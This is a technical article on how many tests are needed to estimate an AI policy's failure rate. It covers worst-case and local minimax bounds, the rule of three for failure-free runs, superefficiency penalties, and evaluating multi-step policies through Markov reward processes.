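# How Many Tests It Takes to Estimate an AI Policy's Failure Rate: Local Minimax and Worst-Case Bounds

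## What a failure rate is and how sample sizes are usually set

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that it fails on a task picked at random from a stated collection of tasks. Evaluators estimate it by running the system on a sample of tasks and counting the failures. More tests make the estimate more accurate but take time and money, so evaluators must decide how many to run. A worst-case bound gives one number of tests that is enough for every system, whatever its failure rate. A local minimax bound gives the number required for a particular system on a particular set of tasks. That number can be far smaller than the usual worst-case figures, or far larger if failures are rare and the evaluator wants to know how rare.

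### Policies, task distributions and failures

A policy is any system that maps inputs or situations to outputs or actions, such as a language model answering questions or a controller moving a robot arm. The task distribution specifies which tasks can come up in a test and how often each one does. A failure criterion sorts every run into pass or fail. Given a policy, a task distribution and a failure criterion, the failure rate p is the probability that the policy fails on one test drawn from the distribution. Results vary because the task is drawn at random and because the policy itself may be random. For example, a language model that samples its output can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

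For example, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced the names and numbers in grade-school maths problems with variables and generated about 100,000 equally likely versions of each problem. In each test they ran a language model K times on one version and took the majority answer, counting a wrong majority or a tie as a failure. On one problem template, with 16 votes per test, they estimated a failure rate of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Changing the number of votes or the range of numbers in the problems can change the failure rate p. One policy paired with one task distribution is an instance, and each instance has its own p, which the evaluator does not know.

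A benchmark is a fixed list of questions, and performance on that list is easily confused with performance on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. An evaluator who cares only about the list can run all of it, so the only source of error is the policy's own randomness. Evaluators are usually more interested in the wider population, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) handles that case by treating the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population".

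The sampled tests may not represent the tasks the policy will be used for, and increasing the sample size does not fix this. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, lists problems that a statistical bound does not control for, including wrong labels, contaminated training data and a mismatch between the test set and the intended distribution. The formulas below account only for random sampling error.

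### Tests as coin tosses

Suppose the tests are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another once p is fixed. (Questions that share a passage or a template break this assumption, and on one reading benchmark Miller's standard errors tripled after a correction for it.) Each test is then a toss of a biased coin. Write X = 1 for a failure and X = 0 for a pass. The mean of X is p. Because X² = X, the mean of X² is also p, and the variance of one test is

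p − p² = p(1 − p).

The natural estimate of p is p̂, the fraction of tests that fail. The number of failures in n independent tests has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n divides its variance by n², so p̂ has variance p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between p̂ and p. With p = 0.1 and 400 tests, the standard error is 0.015. Halving it takes four times as many tests.

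The variance p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, and shrinks towards zero as failures become very rare or very common. Worst-case sample size calculations therefore usually assume p = 1/2.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture p at least 95% of the time if the whole evaluation were repeated many times. For large n, p̂ approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The usual interval therefore extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, giving p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). On HumanEval, a Python coding benchmark with 164 questions, a model that fails a sixth of the questions has a margin of almost 6 percentage points either way.

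Evaluators often leave out the margin of error. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, reports that the literature has mostly treated noisy estimates as deterministic measurements. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the normal interval usually understates the uncertainty dramatically when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. If no test fails, for example, p̂ is zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width, even after only five tests.

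### Two worst-case sizes for the same margin

To plan an evaluation, the evaluator fixes the margin first and solves for n. Take a margin of 0.01, one percentage point, at 95% confidence. Setting 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) equal to ε, the desired margin, gives

n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/ε².

The formula depends on p, the unknown failure rate. The standard approach is to use p = 1/2, the value that makes n largest, which gives n = 1.96²/(4 × 0.01²) = 9,604 tests.

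This number rests on the normal approximation. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 avoids the approximation and holds for every n. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form. For n independent tests that each score 0 or 1, it reduces to

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The proof starts with the chance that the average exceeds p by at least ε. For any λ > 0, this chance is at most exp(−λnε) times the mean of exp(λ Σ(Xᵢ − p)). Because the Xᵢ are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, each at most exp(λ²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. The resulting bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, which gives the factor of 2.

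The 8 in the lemma reflects the worst-case variance. A normal variable with mean zero and variance 1/4 has moment generating function exactly exp(λ²/8), so the lemma in effect treats every coin as if it had the variance of a fair one. The bounds depend only on the range of the outcomes, as stated in the abstract of Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994), so they are no tighter for a policy that fails once in a million tests than for one that fails half the time.

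Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²), which is 18,445 tests for a margin of 0.01. Li applies the same formula to language-model evaluation and gets 738 tests for a margin of 0.05.

The exact worst-case sample size for the plain failure fraction is much closer to the normal approximation's figure than to Hoeffding's. Chen (2007), in *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters*, proved that for each n only finitely many values of p need checking, and checked them by computer. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the answer is 9,651 tests, which is 47 more than the normal approximation gives and just over half what Hoeffding's inequality gives. An older bound that uses only the variance, 1/(4ε²δ) with δ = 0.05 as the permitted chance of a miss, gives 50,000. Part of a "worst-case" number can therefore come from a loose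 inequality, and a better calculation removes that part without weakening the guarantee. The rest comes from guarding against p = 1/2.

### Absolute and relative error

A margin of 0.01 is an absolute error, the distance between the estimate and p. Relative error is that distance divided by p. If the true rate is 0.001, an estimate of 0.004 has an absolute error of only 0.003 but is four times the true rate. Wu and Kawai (2026), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, note that relative precision is useful when the scale of the answer is unknown in advance. This is usually the case for a policy that seldom fails.

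A relative error of 10% means ε = 0.1p, so the normal formula gives about 384(1 − p)/p tests. As p falls below 1/2, this number grows, while the number needed for a fixed absolute error shrinks.

| Failure rate p | Tests for ±0.01 (approx.) | Tests for ±10% of p (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,600 | 384 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 380 | 38,000 |
| 0.001 | 39 | 384,000 |
| 0.00001 | fewer than 1 | 38 million |

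The normal approximation is poor in the lower rows of the middle column, but those rows are right that few tests are enough when p is small. With p = 0.001 and 39 tests, there is a 96% chance that nothing fails, and the resulting estimate of zero is off by only 0.001. An evaluator who knew p was that small would waste effort by running 9,604 tests. But estimating zero without running any tests would also have met the ±0.01 target, so it was probably the wrong target.

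Kim and colleagues do the relative calculation for p = 0.00001 and get 10 million runs. They use a standard error of 10% of p, while the table uses a 95% margin of 10% of p, which requires 1.96² times as many runs.

The numbers in the right-hand column have no upper limit, and this would be true for any estimate, not just the failure fraction. For any number of tests n, an estimation method must give some value v when all n tests pass. If v is zero, the relative error is 100% for every policy that ever fails. If v is positive, the relative error is more than 100% for any policy with a nonzero failure rate below v/2. A policy with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as p approaches zero. So for every n and every method, there is a policy for which the estimate is almost always off by 100% or more, and no finite worst-case sample size exists.

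Assuming a lower bound on p restores a worst case. Chen's theorem for relative error assumes that p is at least some a > 0. The worst case is then roughly p = a, where estimating p to within 10% of its value takes about 384(1 − a)/a tests. But this requires assuming a minimum failure rate before anyone has tested the policy.

### When no test fails

An evaluator who sees no failures can still bound p from above. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, because at any higher rate a clean run would have been a less than one-in-twenty event. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

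upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the limit is close to 3/n, which is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. The rule is cautious because it gives a higher limit than the exact calculation. After 300 clean tests it gives 0.01, and the exact limit is 0.00994. After 10 it gives 0.30, and the exact limit is 0.26.

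Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact form and use it to calculate how many patients a study needs. In their example, a cancer drug causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive an added therapy and none has hearing loss, that is enough to conclude, at 90% confidence, that the therapy brings the rate below 31%. By the same calculation, 299 tests without a failure put a policy's failure rate below 0.01 at 95% confidence, and about 300,000 put it below 0.00001.

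Measuring a p of 0.00001 to within 10% takes the 38 million tests shown in the table. That is over a hundred times the last figure, which is the number needed to show that p is below 0.00001. The smaller number is enough only if no test fails, which depends on luck.

### The worst case over all policies

Decision theory defines the worst case using a measure of average error, such as the average squared distance between the estimate and p. For a given n, each estimation method has a worst-case error, which is its largest average error on any instance. The global minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any method achieves, and the worst-case sample size is the smallest n that brings this risk under the tolerance.

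The textbook minimax method for coin tosses and squared error adds √n/2 imaginary failures and √n/2 imaginary passes to the real results, then reports the fraction of failures in the total. Its root-mean-square error is 1/(2(√n + 1)) for every p. With 9,604 tests that is 0.00505, slightly below the plain fraction's 0.00510 at p = 1/2. But if none of those tests fails, the minimax method still reports a failure rate of about 0.5%. For a policy with p = 0.001, its root-mean-square error is about sixteen times that of the plain fraction. Although the method has the smallest possible worst-case error, it's hard to imagine anyone using it on a policy that rarely fails.

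In practice, evaluators often base the sample size on an assumed failure rate other than 1/2. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) puts the expected score into the normal formula, so a system expected to score 80% needs 246 tests for a margin of 5 points, whereas p = 1/2 would require 385. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) also finds that the necessary sample size depends heavily on expected performance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which is about testing AI systems against a permitted failure limit, works through the case where the true rate is about half the limit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends power analysis where possible. Power analysis calculates how many tests it takes to detect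 an effect of a given size, so it also requires assuming an effect size.

These methods differ in which instance the evaluator uses to compute the sample size. Assuming a fair coin, with a failure rate of one half, is safe for absolute error but calls for more tests than most policies worth deploying need. Guessing the failure rate is easy, but a wrong guess can make the sample many times too small. The local minimax risk compares each instance only with its hardest nearby alternative, so each instance gets its own sample size, but the evaluator doesn't know at the start which instance is being tested.

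## The smallest error any method can reach at a given failure rate

Suppose a policy fails on 3% of tasks. A method that ignores the test results and always reports 3% has no error on this policy. Every other instance also has a method that always reports its correct value, so the smallest error any method can reach on a single known instance is always zero. Cai and Low (2015), in *A Framework For Estimation of Convex Functions*, call this problem "degenerate" and conclude that a measure of difficulty has to involve at least one more instance.

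Always reporting 3% is a bad method because it gives the same answer whether a policy fails on 4% or 40% of tasks. A worst-case bound rules this method out by requiring good performance on every instance, including the fair coin. A local bound also rules it out, but requires good performance only on the instance being studied and on others that are hard to distinguish from it using the tests.

### Two ways to add neighbours

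The older definition comes from work that the statisticians Jaroslav Hájek and Lucien Le Cam published in the early 1970s. It uses a whole neighbourhood of rates around p, which narrows as the number of tests grows. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2024), in *Generalized van Trees inequality*, give the general form. For a failure rate it reads

lim (c → ∞) lim inf (n → ∞) inf_T sup_{|q − p| < c/√n} n · E_q(T − q)² ≥ 1/I(p).

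Here T is any estimation method and E_q is the average over repeated evaluations of a policy with failure rate q. The supremum (sup) is the method's worst error over neighbouring rates, and the infimum (inf) is the smallest such worst error over all methods. The left-hand side is the local asymptotic minimax risk, and the inequality is the Hájek–Le Cam theorem.

I(p) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of a test result changes with p. For one test with outcome X, the derivative of the log-probability is (X − p)/(p(1 − p)), and the Fisher information is its variance, 1/(p(1 − p)). So for large n, no method can keep its squared error much below p(1 − p)/n throughout the neighbourhood. The plain failure fraction matches this bound, with a squared error of exactly p(1 − p)/n.

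This theorem describes a limit, and an evaluator with 39 tests is not at the limit. Cai and Low's definition works for any n and needs only one neighbour:

R_n(p) = sup_q inf_T max{E_p(T − p)², E_q(T − q)²}.

The local minimax risk R_n(p) is defined by pairing p with an alternative rate q. For each q, the best method is the one that minimizes the larger of its errors at p and q, and it may use the fact that the true rate is one of the two. R_n(p) is the largest value of that minimized error over all q. Cai and Low wrote the definition for a different problem, estimating the height of a convex (bowl-shaped) curve at one point from noisy observations. Others have since extended it. For example, *Is Temporal Difference Learning Optimal?* (Khamaru, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) applies both definitions to processes that run over many steps.

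*Local Minimax Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) gives the local definition alongside the global one, which in this notation is inf_T sup_q E_q(T − q)². In the global version, the method is chosen first and has to work for every rate, whereas in the local version two rates are chosen first and the method only has to work for those two, so it can depend on them. The local risk therefore can't be larger than the global risk, and it is often far smaller.

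The hardest alternative is as far from p as a rate can be while still being hard to tell apart from p with the available tests. If p is 0.1, a rate of 0.9 is far away, but a handful of tests would reveal it. A rate of 0.1001 would take millions of tests to detect, but mistaking one for the other would cause an error of only 0.0001.

### Two rates that the tests cannot separate

The smallest achievable error depends on how far apart two failure rates must be for n tests to distinguish them. Suppose the true rate is either p or p + d. Any estimation method can be used to guess which, by choosing p if the estimate is below the midpoint and p + d otherwise. This guess is right whenever the estimate is less than d/2 from the true rate.

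The accuracy of such guesses depends on the total variation distance V, the largest amount by which the probability of any set of test results differs between the two rates. If a guess is wrong with probability a when the rate is p, and with probability b when it is p + d, then a + b is at least 1 − V. So at one of the two rates, the estimate is off by d/2 or more with probability at least (1 − V)/2.

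It remains to bound V. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is another measure of how different two distributions are, and it adds up over independent tests. For a single test it is at most d²/(p(1 − p)), so for n tests it is at most n times that. Pinsker's inequality says that V is at most the square root of half the divergence, which gives

V ≤ √(n d²/(2p(1 − p))).

Everything therefore depends on n d²/(p(1 − p)). While it is below 1/2, V is below 1/2 and no method can reliably separate the two rates. Taking d = √(p(1 − p)/(2n)) makes it exactly 1/2. At one of the two rates, the estimate then has at least a one-in-four chance of being off by d/2, so its squared error is at least

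(1/4) × (d²/4) = p(1 − p)/(32n).

(The same argument works for p above 1/2, with p − d as the alternative.) The root-mean-square error is therefore at least 0.18 standard errors for any method.

*Uniform Inference for Kernel Density Estimators with Dyadic Data* (2022) includes this argument for p = 1/2, with 1/2 + 1/√(8n) as the alternative. With 9,604 tests, the two rates are 0.5 and about 0.5036. Every method has at least a 25% chance of missing by 0.0018 or more at one of these two rates.

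For a fair coin, the local and global bounds differ only by a constant factor, since the global minimax risk is close to 1/(4n) for large n. *The price of similarity in Good-Turing estimation* (2026) gives a short proof that no method has a smaller worst-case error than the one that adds imaginary failures and passes. That method has the smallest possible average error when p is drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on 1/2 (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to √n/2). A method with a smaller worst-case error would have a smaller average error too, which is impossible.

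As p moves away from 1/2, the local bound falls below the global one, because the local bound shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p) and the global bound doesn't change. At p = 0.001 the variance of a test is 250 times smaller than at p = 1/2. Duchi and Ruan (2018), in *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation*, give a similar example from prediction. In a simple logistic model that predicts one of two labels, the global bound comes from the case where the model can only guess at random, but the error falls exponentially as the signal gets stronger. They point out that people usually hope a model will do much better than random guessing, so a bound set by random guessing is of limited use in designing methods.

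### Policies that almost never fail

A policy that fails once in n tests on average passes all n tests with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% for large n. When that happens, the results can't distinguish it from a perfect policy. The quantity p(1 − p)/n doesn't account for this. It goes to zero as p does, even if n is 1, so taken alone it would imply that an evaluator needs no tests to measure a perfect policy.

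Cai and Low's definition can be worked out exactly for p = 0. Suppose the true rate is either 0 or q. A single failure shows that the rate is q. If nothing fails, the method must report some value v. Its mean squared error is v² if the rate is 0, and (1 − q)ⁿ(q − v)² if the rate is q. The best v makes these equal. For q = 1/n, that gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.38/n at both rates. The hardest alternative is q ≈ 2.6/n, where the error is about 0.56/n.

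Much the same reasoning works for any p below about 1/n, with p + 1/n as the alternative. For p up to 1/2, the full lower bound on the root-mean-square error is therefore of order

√(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n.

The second term is larger when np, the expected number of failures in the whole evaluation, is below about 1.

This matters for the policy with p = 0.001, for which the variance formula gives 39 tests for an absolute error of 0.01. The estimate will probably be close enough, but the evaluator can't know that. A policy with a failure rate of 0.01 passes 39 tests in a row 68% of the time, and one with a failure rate of 0.05 does so 14% of the time. At 95% confidence, 39 clean tests only show that the rate is below 0.074. Ruling out a rate of 0.01 takes the 299 clean tests calculated earlier, nearly eight times as many. A policy with p = 0.001 has a 74% chance of passing all 299.

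The 299 is itself a local bound. *Estimation and Inference for Minimizer and Minimum of Convex Functions* (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2023) defines a version of the benchmark for confidence intervals. For a chosen alternative, it is the smallest average length at the original instance among all interval rules that capture the true value at both instances with the required probability. A policy that never fails produces a clean run every time, so it always gets the same interval (leaving aside rules that add randomness of their own). If a policy with failure rate q has more than a 5% chance of a clean run, that interval must include q, or the rule would miss the true rate more than 5% of the time when the rate is q. The shortest possible interval therefore runs from 0 to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the exact limit that the rule of three approximates.

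So as p gets smaller, the number of tests needed for a margin of 0.01 levels off at about 300 for an evaluator who has to demonstrate the result, and not just happen to be right.

### One distance that gives both terms

The variance term and the 1/n term came from separate arguments, but the modulus of continuity produces both. At a given instance, the modulus is the largest change in the target among all instances within a given statistical distance. Using it makes the search for the hardest alternative a geometry problem that doesn't involve estimation methods.

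For convex curves, Cai and Low proved that R_n lies between 1/9 and 1/4 of the square of the modulus at distance 2/√n. The modulus varies a lot from curve to curve, so the squared error in the height at zero shrinks like 1/n for a straight line, n^(−4/5) for the parabola t², and n^(−2/3) for the V-shaped curve |t|. The V is the hardest of the three because another convex curve can cut off its tip, which changes the height at zero, and still match it everywhere else.

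The usual distance for test results is the Hellinger distance H. For two failure rates p and q,

H² = 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q)).

It suits this purpose because 1 − H² multiplies over independent tests. When H² = 1/n for one test, the overlap 1 − H² after n tests is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, again about 0.37. To find the rates within that distance, write each rate as the squared sine of an angle. Then 1 − H² is the cosine of the difference between the two angles, and the condition H² ≤ 1/n limits the difference to about √(2/n). Converting back, the largest rate that n tests have trouble distinguishing from p is roughly

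p + √(8p(1 − p)/n) + 2(1 − 2p)/n.

The bound includes a square-root term and a second term that is zero when p = 0.5. For p = 0.001 and 39 tests, the square-root term is 0.014 and the second term is 0.051.

The distance also depends on what the evaluator sees. Duchi and Ruan study local differential privacy, in which random noise alters each data point before the statistician receives it. They show that total variation distance then replaces Hellinger distance. For two coins, the total variation distance is |p − q|, whatever the value of p. A coin that almost never lands on one side is therefore no easier to measure, up to constant factors, than a fair one.

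An unreliable grader can have a similar effect on an AI evaluation, removing most of the advantage of a low failure rate. Suppose a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, and the evaluator knows this rate exactly. A policy that never fails then appears to fail 10% of the time, so the evaluator has to subtract this background and rescale. Each verdict has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and rescaling divides it by 0.8², giving 0.14. A 95% margin of 0.01 then takes about 5,400 tests, compared with 299 failure-free tests under a perfect grader.

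### Whether beating the bound has a price

A lower bound can hold for every method and still be too low to be useful. *A constrained risk inequality for general losses* (Duchi and Ruan, 2018) gives three conditions for a "completely satisfying" lower bound. The bound should depend on the particular distribution that generates the data, some method should reach it at every distribution in the class, and any method that beats it at one distribution should do worse than the bound at another.

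For failure rates, the plain failure fraction meets the second requirement. Its root-mean-square error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is within a constant factor of the lower bound or below it at every p, and using it doesn't require knowing p. Zhu and colleagues warn that a bound of this kind does not guarantee that any one method reaches it everywhere, because the definition of R_n lets the method depend on the pair of instances. In their own problem, finding the lowest point of a convex function from noisy slopes, they had to construct such a method, and they did so in one dimension, up to a logarithmic factor.

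The third requirement concerns superefficiency, which means beating the bound at a particular instance. A classic example is the statistician Joseph Hodges's estimator, which rounds to a value chosen in advance whenever the data are close to it. Suppose a developer has published a failure rate of 0.1, and an evaluator runs 10,000 tests and reports 0.1 whenever the observed fraction of failures is within 0.01 of it. If the true rate is 0.1, the root-mean-square error is about 0.0003, a tenth of the usual standard error of 0.003. But if the true rate is 0.109, the evaluator still reports 0.1 most of the time, and the root-mean-square error is about 0.0075, or 2.4 times what it would be if the evaluator always reported the observed fraction.

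Duchi and Ruan's constrained risk inequality shows that some penalty of this sort is unavoidable. It extends a 1996 result by Lawrence Brown and Mark Low from squared error to other measures of error. In the squared-error case it says that for any method and any two rates p and q,

error at q ≥ |q − p| − √ρ × (error at p),

where "error" is root-mean-square error and ρ = (1 + (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)))ⁿ.

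By the triangle inequality, |q − p| is at most the average distance from the estimate to q plus the average distance from the estimate to p, with both averages taken over results generated at rate q. The second average equals a weighted average over results generated at rate p, where each result's weight is its probability at rate q divided by its probability at rate p. Since ρ is the average squared weight, the proof then uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the second average by √ρ times the error at p.

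If q is k standard errors from p, then ρ is at most exp(k²). So a method with an error of a tenth of a standard error at p must have an error of at least 1.3 standard errors at a rate 1.84 standard errors away. If its error at p is a hundredth of a standard error, its error must be at least 2.3 standard errors at some other rate. This minimum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the improvement at p, so a method can be much more accurate at one rate while adding fairly little error elsewhere. Cai and Low found the same logarithmic growth for convex curves.

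The penalty looks harsher if the evaluator counts misses instead of averaging errors. Duchi and Ruan consider the chance that an estimate of the mean of normally distributed data misses by one standard error or more. In classical theory, this chance is at least 32% in the limit for almost every true value. If a method brings it down to zero at one value as n grows, the chance rises to 100% across a band of nearby values that starts two standard errors away.

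Very close to p = 0, however, a method can beat the bound without increasing its error at other rates. The plain failure fraction has no error on a policy that never fails, which beats the benchmark of 0.56/n, and its error at every other rate is still the ordinary standard error. The constrained risk inequality gives no penalty here because ρ is infinite, since a single failure proves that the rate isn't zero. The 1/n term is therefore a weaker limit on average error than the variance term. It is still a firm limit on what the evaluator can claim, because no valid interval after a run with no failures can be shorter than the one calculated above.

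### Unknown rates, lost constants and kinks

The failure fraction reaches the local bound and can be computed without knowing p. But the bound depends on p, so we can't use it to choose the number of tests in advance. Choosing when to stop based on the results so far can partly solve this problem.

Two-point arguments also give lower bounds that are too small by a constant factor. The derivation above gave p(1 − p)/(32n), but the correct value for large n is p(1 − p)/n. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla sharpen the two-point bound by using Hellinger distance, which raises the factor from 1/32 to about 0.29. A sample size based on the sharper bound would still be too small by a factor of about 3.5. They conclude that two points may not be enough to recover the exact constant.

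Spreading the alternatives over a whole neighbourhood recovers it. The van Trees inequality, which Takatsu and Kuchibhotla generalise, treats the true rate as a random draw from some distribution Q near p. The worst squared error over the neighbourhood is then at least

1/(I(Q) + n × the average of 1/(q(1 − q))),

where I(Q) measures how concentrated Q is. Take p = 1/2, 9,604 tests and a neighbourhood that extends ten standard errors either side. With the best choice of Q, the bound is about 0.91 × p(1 − p)/n. Wider neighbourhoods bring the factor closer to 1. This gives nearly the Hájek–Le Cam constant for an actual number of tests, where the original theorem only describes a limit.

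Takatsu and Kuchibhotla's own bounds hold for finite samples and don't require independent observations. They also cover targets that are not smooth, which the Hájek–Le Cam theorem does not. For example, if a contract permits a failure rate of L, an evaluator might want to estimate the excess, max(p − L, 0), which has a kink at p = L. The failure rate of the best of several policies also has kinks, wherever two policies tie.

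The local asymptotic risk jumps at a kink. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla's results for max(θ, 0) imply that the limiting risk for the excess is zero for any p below L, because enough tests make it clear that there is no excess. For any p above L, the limiting risk is p(1 − p), the same as for estimating p itself. At p = L it has a more complicated form, and they leave its exact value open. With a finite number of tests the risk doesn't jump, so the limit can be badly misleading close to the kink. If L is 0.01 and p is 0.0099, the limiting risk is zero. But in 1,000 tests the failure fraction exceeds L about 40% of the time, and the evaluator then reports an excess that doesn't exist.

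*Minimax Estimation of Nonregular Parameters and Discontinuity in Minimax Risk* (Song, 2014) tried to remove the jump by also letting the true distribution vary slightly, but the local risk did not change and the jump remained. The finite-sample risk may therefore not converge uniformly to the limiting risk across all distributions as the sample grows. Song leaves open whether this makes the whole local asymptotic theory "dubious in practice" for targets with kinks.

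## Policies that act over many steps

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps before a test ends in a pass or a failure. If the evaluator sees only the final result, each run is still one toss of a coin with failure rate p, and the bounds for coin tosses apply regardless of the number of steps. But some evaluators can restart a run from the middle or test single steps, and others have only logs from a different policy. The observation model specifies what the evaluator may sample, and changing it can make the same failure rate much easier or harder to measure.

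### Failure as a long-run value

A Markov reward process is a standard model of a fixed policy acting in its environment. It consists of a set of states, a reward for each state, and a matrix P that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the run reached it. The value of a state is the average total reward of a run that starts there, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

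The value of a state measures failure if the failure state has a reward of one, every other state has a reward of zero, and the run ends after a failure. A run that fails after T steps then has a total reward of γᵀ, and a run that never fails has zero. With γ = 0.99, a failure after 100 steps counts as 0.37. The value of the starting state is therefore a discounted failure probability. It is also the ordinary failure probability of runs that have a 1% chance of stopping at each step, and so last 100 steps on average.

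The list r contains the reward of each state, and θ contains the value of each state. A state's value is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, so θ = r + γPθ. Solving for θ gives θ = Mr, where M = (I − γP)⁻¹. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the average number of visits to state j in a run that starts from state i, with later visits discounted.

### Testing one step from every state

Khamaru and colleagues study an evaluator who can put the system in any state and watch one step. One sample in their model is one step from every state, so in a process with D states, N samples take N × D steps. They find that the difficulty depends on a quantity ν, defined by

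ν² = maxᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ² σⱼ²,

where σⱼ² is the variance of the next state's value after a step from j. A state adds a lot to ν if runs visit it often and the next step from it is both unpredictable and important. If every possible next state has the same value, the state adds nothing, however often runs pass through it. For a policy that either fails on its first step, with probability p, or never fails, ν² is p(1 − p), the variance of a coin toss.

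Their lower bound uses Cai and Low's definition of local risk, with the error now being the largest error over all states. If the rewards are free of noise, the bound on the average error is

cγν/√N,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the instance. (Noisy rewards add a second term.) The hard alternative changes the transition probabilities by roughly 1/√N, in the direction that moves the values most. As with the two-point bounds for coin tosses, the proof loses a constant factor. Its steps give a c of about 0.04, and a sample size based on that would be hundreds of times too small. A companion result gives the exact constant, but only in the limit of large N.

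The theorem also requires N to be at least

N₀ = max{γ²/(1 − γ)², b²/ν²},

where b is the gap between the largest and smallest values, divided by 1 − γ. The first part of the condition arises because small changes in the transition probabilities accumulate over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With too few samples, the alternative is so far from the original instance that the change in the values is no longer roughly proportional to the change in the probabilities, and the proof breaks down.

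The usual way to estimate the values is temporal-difference learning. It starts from a guess and, after each sampled step, moves the estimate for the current state a little towards the observed reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. Averaging all the estimates made along the way reduces the noise. Khamaru and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, this averaged version reaches the local bound as N goes to infinity, but in their simulations it did not reach the bound even at large sample sizes.

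They then improved it with variance reduction, a technique from optimisation. The method works in rounds, each of which starts by fixing a reference estimate and using a large batch of samples to measure the average update there. Each later step uses a single sample to measure how the update at the current estimate differs from the update at the reference, then adds the batch average. Because the two estimates are close and share the same sample, most of the noise cancels. The resulting error matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, provided N is at least of order 1/(1 − γ)³.

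### How much the difficulty varies at γ = 0.99

The simulations used a process with two states. State 1 is like a working machine, and state 2 is like a broken one. In state 1 the reward is 1 per step, and at each step the process moves to state 2 with probability (1 − γ)/(3γ) and then stays there forever. The reward in state 2 is 1 − (1 − γ)^λ per step, which is 0 at λ = 0 and approaches 1 as λ grows.

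With γ = 0.99, a breakdown happens about once in 297 steps. Solving for the values gives ν² ≈ 0.106 × (1 − γ)^(2λ−3). The factor (1 − γ)^(2λ−3) falls from a million at λ = 0 to one at λ = 1.5.

| λ | Value lost in a breakdown | ν² | Samples for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 106,000 | 10 million |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 1,060 | 104,000 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 10.6 | 1,040 |
| 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.106 | 10 |

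The last column comes from setting the large-sample standard error, γν/√N, equal to 0.1. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a worst-case requirement of order 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million samples, whatever the value of λ.

But N₀ is 9,801 in every row, because the term γ²/(1 − γ)² does not depend on λ. The last two entries in the table are below this minimum, so the theorem does not support them. An evaluator may still need far fewer than 9,801 samples. At λ = 1.5 the two rewards are 1 and 0.999, and one sample reveals both. Every value must then lie between 99.9 and 100, whatever the transition probabilities are, so an estimate of 99.95 is off by at most 0.05. Khamaru and colleagues leave open the true limits below N₀ when rewards are free of noise. The minimum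 makes more sense when rewards are noisy, because small errors in the reward add up over 100 steps.

Their results also leave a gap between the lower bound, which applies from about 10⁴ samples, and the guarantee for their improved method, which applies from about 10⁶, before logarithms and constants. They do not know whether either minimum is necessary. The constants are also large. With two states and a 5% chance of missing the guarantee, their formula gives more than 100 million samples for the first batch alone. The method did much better in simulations. With 8/(1 − γ)³ samples, which would be 8 million here, its error changed with γ at the rate the lower bound predicts.

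In both theory and simulation, one process can be far harder to evaluate than another with the same γ. The evaluator can't compute ν beforehand because it depends on the unknown transition probabilities, but a stopping procedure called EmpIRE estimates ν as samples come in.

### Restarting from a near miss

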